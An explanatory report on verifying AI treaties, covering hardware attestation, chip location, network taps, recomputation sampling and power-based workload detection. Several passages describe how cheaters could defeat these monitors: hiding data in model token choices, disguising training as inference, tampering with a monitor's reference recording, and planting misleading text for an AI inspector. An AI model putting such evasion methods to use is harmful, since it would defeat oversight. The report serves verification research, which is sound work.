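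The Nevada explosion cost $25 million, which was not unusual for a test there. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American nonprofit, credits the experiment with leading to ratification in December 1990. This is plausible because the experiment addressed the exact point in dispute. But the leaders who ordered it already wanted to settle the dispute, and relations between the two countries were improving for many other reasons.

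### Tools without a treaty in force

Verifying warhead dismantlement is harder in one respect, because the evidence an inspector needs, such as the radiation from a warhead's plutonium, can reveal how the weapon works. Two programmes tried to solve this problem, and neither led to a treaty.

In the Trilateral Initiative, from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked out how the agency could check material from dismantled weapons without learning secrets. Their engineers developed "information barriers", which hide a sensitive measurement from the inspector and show only whether the object passed. They also drafted a model agreement, but neither country put any material under it.

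Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. They held exercises in which inspectors followed the dismantlement of a mock warhead, and built their own information barrier. Through the exercises, a country with nuclear weapons and one without them learned how to work together on such inspections, but there was no disarmament treaty to apply the results to.

VERTIC's proposed group would have continued this work. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 175 to 0 to set up a group of government experts to study disarmament verification. But states that agree on the value of verification may still have nothing they want to verify, and participants in VERTIC's workshops the next year described joint research as something to do while political conditions were unfavourable.

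The comprehensive test ban has a working monitoring system, but the treaty is still not in force. The United States was the first country to sign it, in September 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of them have not, including the United States, Russia and China.

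The member states built the system anyway. Its secretariat had nine staff in March 1997 and has since grown to run about 300 monitoring facilities worldwide. The network has detected and located North Korean nuclear tests, as EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb* describes, and its data has helped earthquake agencies. Building early therefore produced a working monitoring system, but no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect.

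### What the cases can show

The table compares when each effort began with what came of it.

| Effort | Years | Politics when it began | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vela's seismology | From 1959 | Test-ban talks under way | Desired capability by the late 1960s, after the talks had ended |
| Group of Scientific Experts | 1976–1996 | Little appetite for a full ban | Basis of the 1996 treaty's seismic network |
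| Private seismic stations | From 1986 | 1974 treaty unratified | First Western instruments at a Soviet test site |
| Joint Verification Experiment | 1987–1988 | 1974 treaty unratified, both sides seeking a solution | Treaty ratified in 1990 |
| Trilateral Initiative | 1996–2002 | No binding agreement to serve | Prototypes and an unused model agreement |
| UK-Norway Initiative | From 2007 | No disarmament treaty to serve | Exercises and prototypes |
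| Test-ban monitoring system | From 1997 | Treaty signed | Working network, treaty not in force |

Seven efforts are too few to support statistical conclusions, and they are not independent, because five of them concern nuclear testing and often involved the same people. People who argue for early investment also have a reason to pick the successes. A fair count would include the verification projects that governments abandoned before anyone wrote their history, and nobody knows how many there were.

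It is also hard to tell whether verification work led to agreements or the prospect of agreements led to the work. The United States expanded Vela because it was already negotiating, and the Joint Verification Experiment followed a summit. In both cases, interest in a deal produced the investment. The Group of Scientific Experts is better evidence that verification tools can come before a deal, but the end of the Cold War did far more than the group's work to make the 1996 treaty possible.

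The history of the test ban allows a rough comparison, because the obstacles changed over time. In 1963 leaders wanted a full ban but thought the verification tools were inadequate. By the 1970s the tools were much better, but governments kept testing for another two decades. In the mid-1990s governments had both the tools and the will, and they finished a treaty in under three years. This fits the view that verification tools help mainly when governments want a deal. It doesn't prove that the tools were essential, because governments eager for a treaty might have designed a monitoring system during the talks.

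The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty was a closed deal in Coe and Vaynman's sense. It has no verification provisions because each side expected to detect violations with its own instruments.

### Decades then, years now

Vela took almost a decade to reach the capability the United States had wanted, despite generous funding. If a programme for AI started in late 2026 and took as long, it would succeed around 2035. If it took 20 years, as long as the Group of Scientific Experts worked, it would finish in 2046. The lab leaders forecast fully automated AI research in 2028, and IFP also cites a simple model by the research organisation METR in which over 99% of AI research tasks are automated in 2032. If either forecast is right, an AI programme that moved at the pace of the nuclear ones would finish too late.

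AI verification may not have to develop as slowly as test-ban verification did. Seismologists had to wait for earthquakes and explosions and place instruments around the world. Engineers can test an AI verification device in one data centre at any time. The Group of Scientific Experts also spent years waiting for communications technology to improve and for governments to want a treaty. Once governments were willing, the Joint Verification Experiment took nine months from the summit to the second explosion. But that experiment, like the private stations, drew on decades of earlier work on measuring explosions, while AI verification has only a few years of research behind it.

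In other ways, AI is harder to verify than nuclear testing. Checking what a data centre computes usually requires the owner's cooperation, whereas seismic waves cross borders whether or not the tester cooperates. Chips and training methods also keep changing, while the physics of seismic waves does not. In these respects AI verification looks more like verifying warhead dismantlement, where the evidence is close to secret information and no treaty has yet used the verification tools.

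The political parallel is weaker still. Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, thinks people can learn from nuclear history how to approach AI verification, but can learn little from it about whether rivals will want restraint. Some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting that neither could escape the other's weapons. The leader in an AI race may not accept that it is similarly vulnerable.

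## Security features built into AI chips

AI chips already have some of the security features a verifier would need, because ordinary customers want them too. For example, a bank that rents chips in another company's data centre wants to know that the chips are genuine and that company can't read the bank's data. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually leave a smaller margin of error than any other verification method, because they give the most direct view of what a chip is doing. They also expect severe security problems, partly because each side would have to rely on chips from suppliers it doesn't trust.

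### The chain of trust

The chain starts with a pair of very large numbers called keys. The maker places the private key inside the hardware, where it should stay for the life of the chip, and the chip uses it to sign messages. Anyone who has the matching public key can check a signature but can't forge one.

A verifier also needs evidence that a public key belongs to a real chip. The maker provides this with certificates, which are signed statements about who owns a key. Nvidia's *TPM Certificates* describes how this works for a switch tray, a unit that passes data between chips. Nvidia's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies a key for each factory, which certifies the key in the device. A small security processor holds the device's private key and signs reports with it. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the company's AI chips) also receive a certificate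 during manufacture, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026).

The next link is secure boot. When the chip starts, it runs a small piece of code that nobody can change after manufacture. This code checks the maker's signature on the firmware, the software that controls the chip's basic functions, and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. The firmware can check the next layer of software in the same way. The chip also calculates a fingerprint of each layer, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.

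A verifier can then ask for an attestation, a signed report containing these fingerprints. The verifier includes a random number in the request, and the chip signs that number along with the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The verifier checks that the certificates lead back to a root key it trusts, that the signature is valid, and that the fingerprints match those of approved software.

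These features are commercially available. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a service that data-centre operators use to monitor their chips, compares GPU firmware with reference lists for each version, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*. Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026 and published the code that runs on customers' servers so that outsiders can audit it (Nvidia, 2026). It provides attestation for the two latest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not for the older Hopper chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

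In a treaty, such a report could support the claim that a particular genuine chip was running approved firmware when it answered. But the firmware can be the same whether the chip is training a forbidden model or serving a chatbot, so a verifier enforcing a limit on training also needs to know about the program running on top. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. Even if both sides trust the system software and it can read the chip's memory, someone still has to work out what a program does when its owner may have disguised it. If researchers solve this, chips could keep logs of their work for confidential analysis.

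The chain also depends on the holder of the root key, which for these products is Nvidia. The holder could certify a fake chip, and a designer or manufacturer could hide a flaw in a real one. A Chinese verifier checking American data centres would therefore rely on an American company. Baker and colleagues want engineers to develop open designs for the security parts, which both sides could inspect, and a way to scan a finished chip to confirm that it matches the design. Chipmakers would then have to adopt those designs, and states might have to replace chips that are too insecure.

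### Confidential computing

Confidential computing keeps data secret by processing it in a closed-off area of the hardware called a trusted execution environment. Nothing outside this area can read what is inside, not even the machine owner's operating system. Data stays encrypted on its way in and out. Before sending anything secret, a user requests an attestation to confirm that the protection is on and the expected software is loaded. Harack would already use confidential computing to check ordinary commercial models.

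Trusted execution environments would be useful for testing models. A treaty might require a test for dangerous biological knowledge. The prover doesn't want to hand over its model, and the verifier doesn't want to hand over its questions, because the prover could train the model to pass the test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that both sides approve a test program in advance and run it in a trusted execution environment, so that the chip releases only the result. The verifier also needs to confirm that the tested model is the one the prover actually uses, which it can do by comparing fingerprints of the weights and code in both places.

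The result is good evidence that a known program tested a known model and produced a certain score. It doesn't show what other chips were doing at the time, or what the same chip did an hour later, so it helps check declared work but does little to reveal undeclared work. The result is also only as informative as the test, and Scher and Thiergart think the science of testing models is still at an early stage.

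In principle, a prover could do without special hardware by using zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a statement without revealing anything else. IFP rules this out for now because using them for AI would take far too much computation.

Recent Nvidia GPUs already support confidential computing, but Scher and Thiergart share Harack's doubt that it would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. A cloud customer worries mainly about a careless or dishonest data-centre operator, while a treaty verifier has to consider a government that owns the chips, can take some to a laboratory, and has years to study them.

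### Location by signal delay

A chip that can sign messages can also give evidence of where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum. If the round trip takes t seconds, the chip can be no further away than

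d = 300,000 × t/2 km

No signal travels faster than light, so if a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip must be within 1,500 km. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, so the limit is about 1,000 km if the signal went by fibre. Replies to several servers narrow the area further.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip's owner claims to keep it nearby. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 km away. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. A reply after 20 milliseconds doesn't, because the chip could then be up to 3,000 km away. It doesn't show that the chip is in China either, since busy networks, indirect cables and the chip's own processing can make the chip seem further away than it is, though never nearer.

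The server measures the distance to whatever device signed the reply. If someone has extracted the chip's private key, that device may not be the chip, so the verifier can't use the measurement to locate the chip. Scher and Thiergart call protecting the key the main security issue for this method, and they think chips probably need better protection against tampering before states can rely on the method.

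In a treaty, the method could support a claim that declared chips are still in the declared region. It doesn't require a visit, and it may reveal only a chip's general location. Missing replies are harder to interpret. If a state declares 100,000 chips and 97,000 of them reply, the other 3,000 may be broken, switched off or gone, and someone would have to visit to find out. Under Baker and colleagues' definition of large-scale use, 3,000 chips are enough to matter. The method also can't find chips that nobody registered.

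Nvidia has built software that estimates a chip's location using the chip's confidential-computing functions and the communication delay to servers that Nvidia runs, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia planned to support Blackwell chips first and was looking for ways to include the older Hopper and Ampere generations. The software became part of Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia introduced in December 2025.

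Customers could initially choose whether to install Nvidia's monitoring software. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that this made it a poor defence against smuggling, because an operator with something to hide could decline. The software also can't disable a chip that turns up in the wrong country. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, by early November 2026 Nvidia reportedly required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol before they could become official partners, but it did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

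On 30 November Nvidia went further, announcing that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. This is a useful field trial, but each of the largest data centres being built in 2025 was meant to hold hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Nvidia did not say when the requirement would take effect or exactly how auditors would confirm a location. TecnoAndroid points out that the number of chips covered doesn't show how well the software would catch diverted ones.

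### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The features described so far report on a chip but do not stop its owner from breaking the rules. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, could also prevent some violations. FlexHEG would pair each AI chip with a secure processor that checks the chip's work against agreed rules and can limit what the chip does.

IFP describes four components. The "guarantee processor" does the checking and signs the results. An interlock places it in the path of the data entering and leaving the AI chip, so the processor doesn't have to rely on the rest of the machine. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds the system and, if it detects interference, erases the secret keys and disables the chip. A secure update mechanism lets engineers fix flaws and change the rules later.

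If a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the guarantee processors would count the operations that each chip contributes to a job and add up the totals, because a large job uses thousands of chips. They would then sign a report that the job had stayed below the limit. In a stricter version, they would stop any unlicensed job at the limit. They could also compare snapshots of a chip's memory with the declared work, or control which other chips it exchanges data with, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. IFP's more ambitious proposal is for the hardware to confirm that a developer did not train a model on data relevant to biological weapons. That seems much harder than counting operations, because someone would have to define such data precisely enough for a processor to recognise it.

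Stopping a violation is better than discovering it later because the state has no time to benefit from cheating before it is detected, provided that no one breaches the enclosure and the state has no other chips.

FlexHEG is much less mature than attestation or location software. IFP's plan is a three-year programme to reach a mature prototype, which industry would then develop into a product. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues also think some versions could be added to existing chips, but they think the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chip, so the version that arrives soonest may be the easiest to defeat.

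Physical tampering is the main worry, since the enclosure may have to withstand a state that can practise on as many chips as it likes. O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on an August 2024 workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, list protection against such tampering as an open problem. A very sensitive enclosure would also be expensive to own, because a clumsy repair could destroy a working chip. The update mechanism is another risk, since whoever controls it could change what the chips allow. IFP wants engineers to develop the whole system in the open so that independent experts can look for hidden weaknesses.

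### Chips that are good only at inference

A simpler way to limit training is to use hardware that is bad at it. Training a large model spreads the work across thousands of chips, which constantly send one another corrections to the weights. Inference needs far less communication between groups of chips, because each group can hold a complete model and send out only its answers.

Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could allow the group to generate text but make it impractical to use in a large training run. As a rough estimate, a group writing 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second at 4 bytes each sends out 0.4 megabytes per second. If it were helping to train a model with a trillion weights, it might have to send 2 bytes per weight, or 2 terabytes, at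 every step. Over a connection just fast enough for the text, each step would take 58 days, and a large training run has many thousands of steps. Even over a connection 1,000 times faster, each step would take more than 80 minutes.

The gap is smaller in practice, because researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. A verifier would have to set the limit with a wide margin and keep checking that nobody had added other connections. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between chips. This could help confirm which chips work together and, if the rules required it, cap the size of the group.

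Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could limit the connections of existing chips with minor changes to current technology, as long as inspectors had physical access. An inference-only chip would instead have the restriction built into its design. Companies already sell inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, but they design them to be efficient rather than to make training difficult. A chip for a treaty would have to stay bad at training even after a state's best engineers had tried to improve it. Scher and Thiergart include such chips among the tools whose development needs to start early.

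Either version could support a claim that a data centre contributed little to any large training run, without anyone examining the models inside. A treaty could even rely mainly on such chips. But most chips now in data centres are good at both training and inference, so states would have to replace them, restrict their connections or monitor them in another way. And if the dangerous activity is inference, such as running thousands of AI researchers, the restriction doesn't address it.

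### What export controls could leave for a treaty

The strongest political pressure for these features comes from concern about smuggling. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and members of Congress want to know where exported chips end up. They introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

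By early December 2026 it was close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Congress had not yet voted on the final package.

The government could enforce the Chip Security Act without getting any new feature into a chip. The March version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), accepts a range of software, hardware and physical mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits". It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the Act more narrowly, as requiring chipmakers to track the location of their processors.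 But ZDNet Korea reports that the bill does not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and that the department could waive some of the rules. Eastland reports few changes since the March version and describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring.

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him it could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account, but its decision a few weeks later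 to impose its own software on customers makes the account easier to believe. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, had concluded in September that signal-based checks were the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

Some of this work would carry over to a treaty. O'Gara and colleagues think location checks could eventually support international agreements that allow advanced chips only in countries that follow agreed standards. A treaty body could reuse the methods for issuing keys and certificates, and perhaps some of the servers. Engineers would also know how often chips fail to reply for innocent reasons, which a verifier needs to know before treating a missing reply as suspicious.

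But export controls miss many of the chips that a deal between the United States and China would need to cover. The Act applies to chips that companies send to foreign countries or move within them, and Nvidia's new requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States. Neither covers the large American data centres that China would most want to check, or Chinese data centres that use Chinese-made chips. The reports also go to an American company for use in American audits, and Chinese regulators have already asked Nvidia whether its location features could be back doors.

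Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, according to Infobae. It would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. This would be closer to what a treaty needs, because a licence can limit what a chip does as well as help to locate it. The bill would also let the US government decide which chips run. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, and a rival country would probably insist on being one of them.

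## Devices and recomputation added to existing data centres

States could check their existing chips from the outside instead of replacing them. Engineers would attach monitoring devices to a data centre's cables and power supplies, and a separate group of computers would rerun a sample of the data centre's work. Baker and colleagues think such devices could be the best way to make insecure chips verifiable, but nobody has yet built a complete system.

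### Following one answer through the system

In the earlier example, the owner of a data centre with 100,000 chips declared that it had spent June training one model and serving another. Suppose that on 12 June a customer asked a question about tax and received an answer. The verifier wants to know whether that answer came from the model the owner said it was serving.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the evidence with a network tap, a device that copies passing data, on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. When an answer leaves the data centre, the tap calculates a fingerprint of it and sends only the fingerprint to the verifier, while the prover keeps the answer itself. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical cable without any electronics, gives the prover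 a copy of whatever the verifier receives, so the prover can confirm that the tap sends nothing but fingerprints.

In July the verifier picks that fingerprint at random. The prover sends the question, the answer, the model and its settings to a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides accept as secure. The prover can't substitute a different answer, because the fingerprint wouldn't match. The cluster runs the question through the model again and compares the two answers. It can also test whether the model meets the treaty's rules. The verifier learns only whether the answer passed or failed.

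Training can be checked in much the same way. The prover saves copies of the model's weights at regular intervals, and the cluster starts from one copy, repeats the declared training and checks whether the result matches the next. But Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, warn that a prover could pass off the results of other computing, such as the output of an undeclared model, as training data. Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an open problem.

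Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order". Cankaya and colleagues suggest using the same type of hardware as the prover uses, without trusting it, and placing taps around it to control what leaves. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* outlines a complete system. Its author hopes critics will try to break the system on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

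The tap also has to stop the prover from sending secret results out in ordinary traffic. A cheating prover could hide a message in unused parts of a data packet or in the gaps between packets. Cankaya and colleagues' device would overwrite the unused parts with random numbers and release packets on a fixed schedule. Each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two, so neither could control the random numbers.

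Hidden messages in the model's answers are harder to stop. AI models choose their words partly at random, and a cheat could encode data in those choices. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even with recomputation, about 0.1 bits per token could still be hidden this way. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens per second, that would be 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the cheat controls every answer, but hidden messages are still by far the largest leak they expect to remain.

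They have not yet tested the device in hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, whereas a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Existing equipment can do some of the device's tasks at that speed. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Taps at the edge of a site make it harder to get the results of a secret training run out, but they don't prevent the run. To observe the run, the verifier would need taps on the cables between chips, which carry much more data. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the edge would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's upfront price, but thinks that operators would probably have to introduce the internal taps in phases. Researchers would also have to learn how to confirm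 from the internal traffic that the chips ran only the declared work.

### How many samples are enough

Suppose that the prover divides its declared work into segments and that a share f of them is false. If the trusted cluster reruns n segments chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of segments are misreported (f = 1%) and the verifier checks 300 of them (n = 300), the chance of catching at least one false report is about 95%. The total number of segments has little effect on this chance as long as it is much larger than the sample. The verifier needs more checks to detect misreporting of a smaller share. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would expose misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% confidence.

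If each segment is one chip working for one hour, 1% of June's 72 million segments equals the work 1,000 chips can do in the month. The verifier would have a 95% chance of exposing the lie by rerunning 300 segments, which would take 16 equally fast chips about 19 hours. Training is harder to divide, because thousands of chips work on each step together, and a small cluster may take a long time to repeat even one step.

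The formula assumes that a false segment always fails the test. If false segments fail only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance of catching the prover. The test must also pass nearly all honest work. If 1% of honest segments failed, an audit of 300 segments would raise at least one false alarm about 95% of the time, so the verifier would need to investigate further before accusing anyone.

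The prover must also be unable to predict which segments the verifier will check, or it could be honest about only those. The verifier should therefore receive the fingerprints before it chooses the segments.

The most serious assumption is that the prover has declared all its work. A sample of declared segments, however large, can't include secret work.

### Why honest reruns can differ

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. A machine that keeps four digits calculates (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 1,000, because it rounds away each 0.4, but it calculates 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 1,001. An AI chip does an enormous number of additions, and their order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests the chip is handling.

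These small differences can change a model's choice of word, which may then change the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though the software always chose the most likely next token. A verifier that required identical text would therefore accuse honest provers.

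DiFR (short for "divergence from reference") instead measures how far the prover's choices are from those the verifier would expect. A model gives each possible next token a score, l. To vary the answers, the software adds a random number, g, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, T. It then picks the token with the highest total:

z = l + T × g

The software generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so the verifier can reproduce them if the prover shares the seed. For each token in the prover's answer, the verifier subtracts that token's total from the highest total in its own calculation. The result is zero if both sides chose the same token.

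Suppose the verifier calculates totals of 7.31 for "cat", 7.30 for "dog" and 3.20 for "fish". If the prover's answer contains "dog", the difference from the highest total is only 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it contains "fish", the difference is 4.11, which is suspicious. The verifier averages many such differences and compares the average with what honest machines produce.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models, the largest with about 30 billion weights. More than 98% of tokens typically matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the test almost perfectly detected a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits each, which companies sometimes do to save money. Detecting subtler changes took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

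The standard test worked less well on the largest model. It could not reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the honest comparison included two types of chip, but it could when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the prover. A completely different model should be easier to detect than a small change in temperature. However, most of these tests imitated careless or cost-cutting companies, and a hostile state would try harder to avoid detection.

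A second version of DiFR compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit compression. But it can't confirm that the model wrote the text, because a cheat could write anything, run the correct model on it afterwards and obtain a valid record.

Rerunning the model is also practical because the verifier can process a finished answer all at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it token by token. By contrast, Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to prove mathematically that a model with 7 billion weights processed a single token correctly.

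Engineers may eventually be able to remove the differences. Cankaya and colleagues note that many systems already give identical results when the hardware, software and settings stay the same, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software designed to do this at scale. If provers used such software, verifiers could demand exact matches, which would also leave little room for hidden messages in the answers.

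### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

Compute accounting looks for undeclared work by comparing the declared total, once the trusted cluster has checked it, with an independent estimate of how much computing the chips did.

Electricity is an obvious thing to measure, because every calculation uses some. But a prover could do its declared work unusually efficiently and spend the energy it saves on secret work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much a cheat could hide from a perfect meter. Leaving out cooling and other overheads, the energy limit is

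H = D × (r₁ − r₀)/s

D is the number of declared operations, r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs per declared operation, and s is the energy cost of a hidden operation. In an invented example, the declared work fills half the machine's capacity and uses between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy per operation. If a hidden operation uses 0.8 units, the prover can hide work equal to 25% of the machine's capacity. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

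On Nvidia A100 chips, power measurements alone could not rule out hidden work equal to as much as 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a less precise number format that the chip processes faster. The 116% is an upper limit, but the researchers found a schedule that would hide work amounting to at least 41% of capacity.

With the strictest extra conditions, which included rerunning the declared work under known operating conditions, the limit fell to 5.9%. This is a big improvement, but in a data centre with 100,000 chips it still equals the work of 5,900 chips, which would be enough for a large-scale violation by Baker and colleagues' definition. The calculation also assumes that the declared work really took place, so compute accounting and recomputation depend on each other.

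### Recognising training from outside

Sensors may be better at recognising the type of work than at measuring the amount. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, and their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they also devised ways to disguise training and improved the detector. On the hardest disguises that were new to the detector, accuracy ranged from 43% to 87%.

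A chip's owner could fake these readings unless the hardware prevented it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores whether measuring calculation speed and memory delays might show how busy a chip is, even if the verifier doesn't trust the chip or the computer around it.

An external sensor can measure a chip's activity without relying on the chip's own reports. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and sampled the current 10 million times a second. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models not in its training data. Training stands out mainly because the chip periodically pauses its heavier calculations to update the weights, which causes a brief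 dip in power.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. The most successful mixed small updates to a few of the model's parameters into long stretches of inference. Without prior exposure to this method, the detector caught it 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. After they added a rule to look for the dip, the detector caught it at least 98% of the time. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so cheating would be slower even when it went undetected.

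*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson recorded the current of one H200 during permitted work, then looked for departures from that recording. When training and inference alternated on the chip, the monitor detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at one per 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips with a sensor each would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

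The method also depends on a reference recording that no one has tampered with. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to the about 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold could stop the monitor from detecting one kind of hidden training. Because the monitor then raised no alarms, it appeared to be working. Inspectors would have to control the recording and later run known examples of training to test the monitor. Kimpson used a small model on a single chip and did not test the disguise that had worked best against the other detectors.

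A power meter for the whole site would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham modelled such a meter and concluded that it could detect training in which many chips work in step, and that hiding such training from it would be expensive. They did not test one in a working data centre.

### Bandwidth limits, memory wiping and AI inspectors

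The slow connections described earlier would leave a verifier with less to detect, because they keep groups of chips from usefully joining a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could enforce the bandwidth limit without seeing the prover's code, and a tap on each connection could confirm that traffic stays below it.

Wiping memory would make it harder to continue a secret training run, because the run has to store its partly trained weights somewhere. The verifier could send enough random data to fill a chip's memory, then ask for a fingerprint of that data. If the chip has no spare room and must reply before it could fetch the data from elsewhere, it can answer correctly only by overwriting what was there. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of its own memory. The wipe would also have to cover the server's other memory and its disks, since otherwise the prover could copy the weights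 back.

Some checks require judgement, such as deciding whether a training program contains a disguised second purpose. An AI system could examine the code and data inside the trusted cluster and report only its conclusion. Both sides would then erase its memory. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an AI agent acting for the verifier could give much stronger guarantees against leaks. Scher and Thiergart think this could allow checks of complex properties, but only if AI technology develops favourably. Both sides would have to trust the same AI system, even though the prover might plant misleading text in the prover's own files or the AI system's developer might have built in a bias.

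### The Amodo and Lucid pilots

The published experiments mostly test one part of the process at a time. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200 chips, but its announcement reports no results. Amodo is also working on packet fingerprints, power analysis and memory wiping. The measurements by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson came from a single H200 that Amodo hosts, so they don't show whether the larger system works.

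Lucid Computing, a startup, is preparing to have outsiders test its system by attacking it. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes Lucid's first set-up, two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. Lucid would use them to test three claims, including one about where the computing takes place. A host institute would provide an independent team to try to defeat the checks, and Lucid would not see the team's test plan in advance. The rules require publication of the results even if the system fails. Amodo, another company, says that the testbed is already operating and that a government funds the attacking team, but neither company's description reports any results.

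Lucid Computing also offers researchers free access to a site in Sunnyvale, California, if they agree to publish what they find. Its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* lists one installed cabinet there and does not guarantee that AI chips will be available.

Cankaya and colleagues argue that testing their tap on even a single server could be representative, because a larger site would mostly need more of the same equipment. This seems reasonable for recording traffic. But a test on 16 chips can't show how often false alarms would occur in a data centre with 100,000, or how inspectors would handle them.

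## Inspectors, chip registers and intelligence

Network taps and sensors can check only the chips a verifier knows about. Verifiers depend mostly on inspectors, records and intelligence agencies to find the rest and to make sure the known chips are not moved. This work needs less new technology than the monitoring devices do, and a government can start some of it without a rival's permission.

### Counting chips on site

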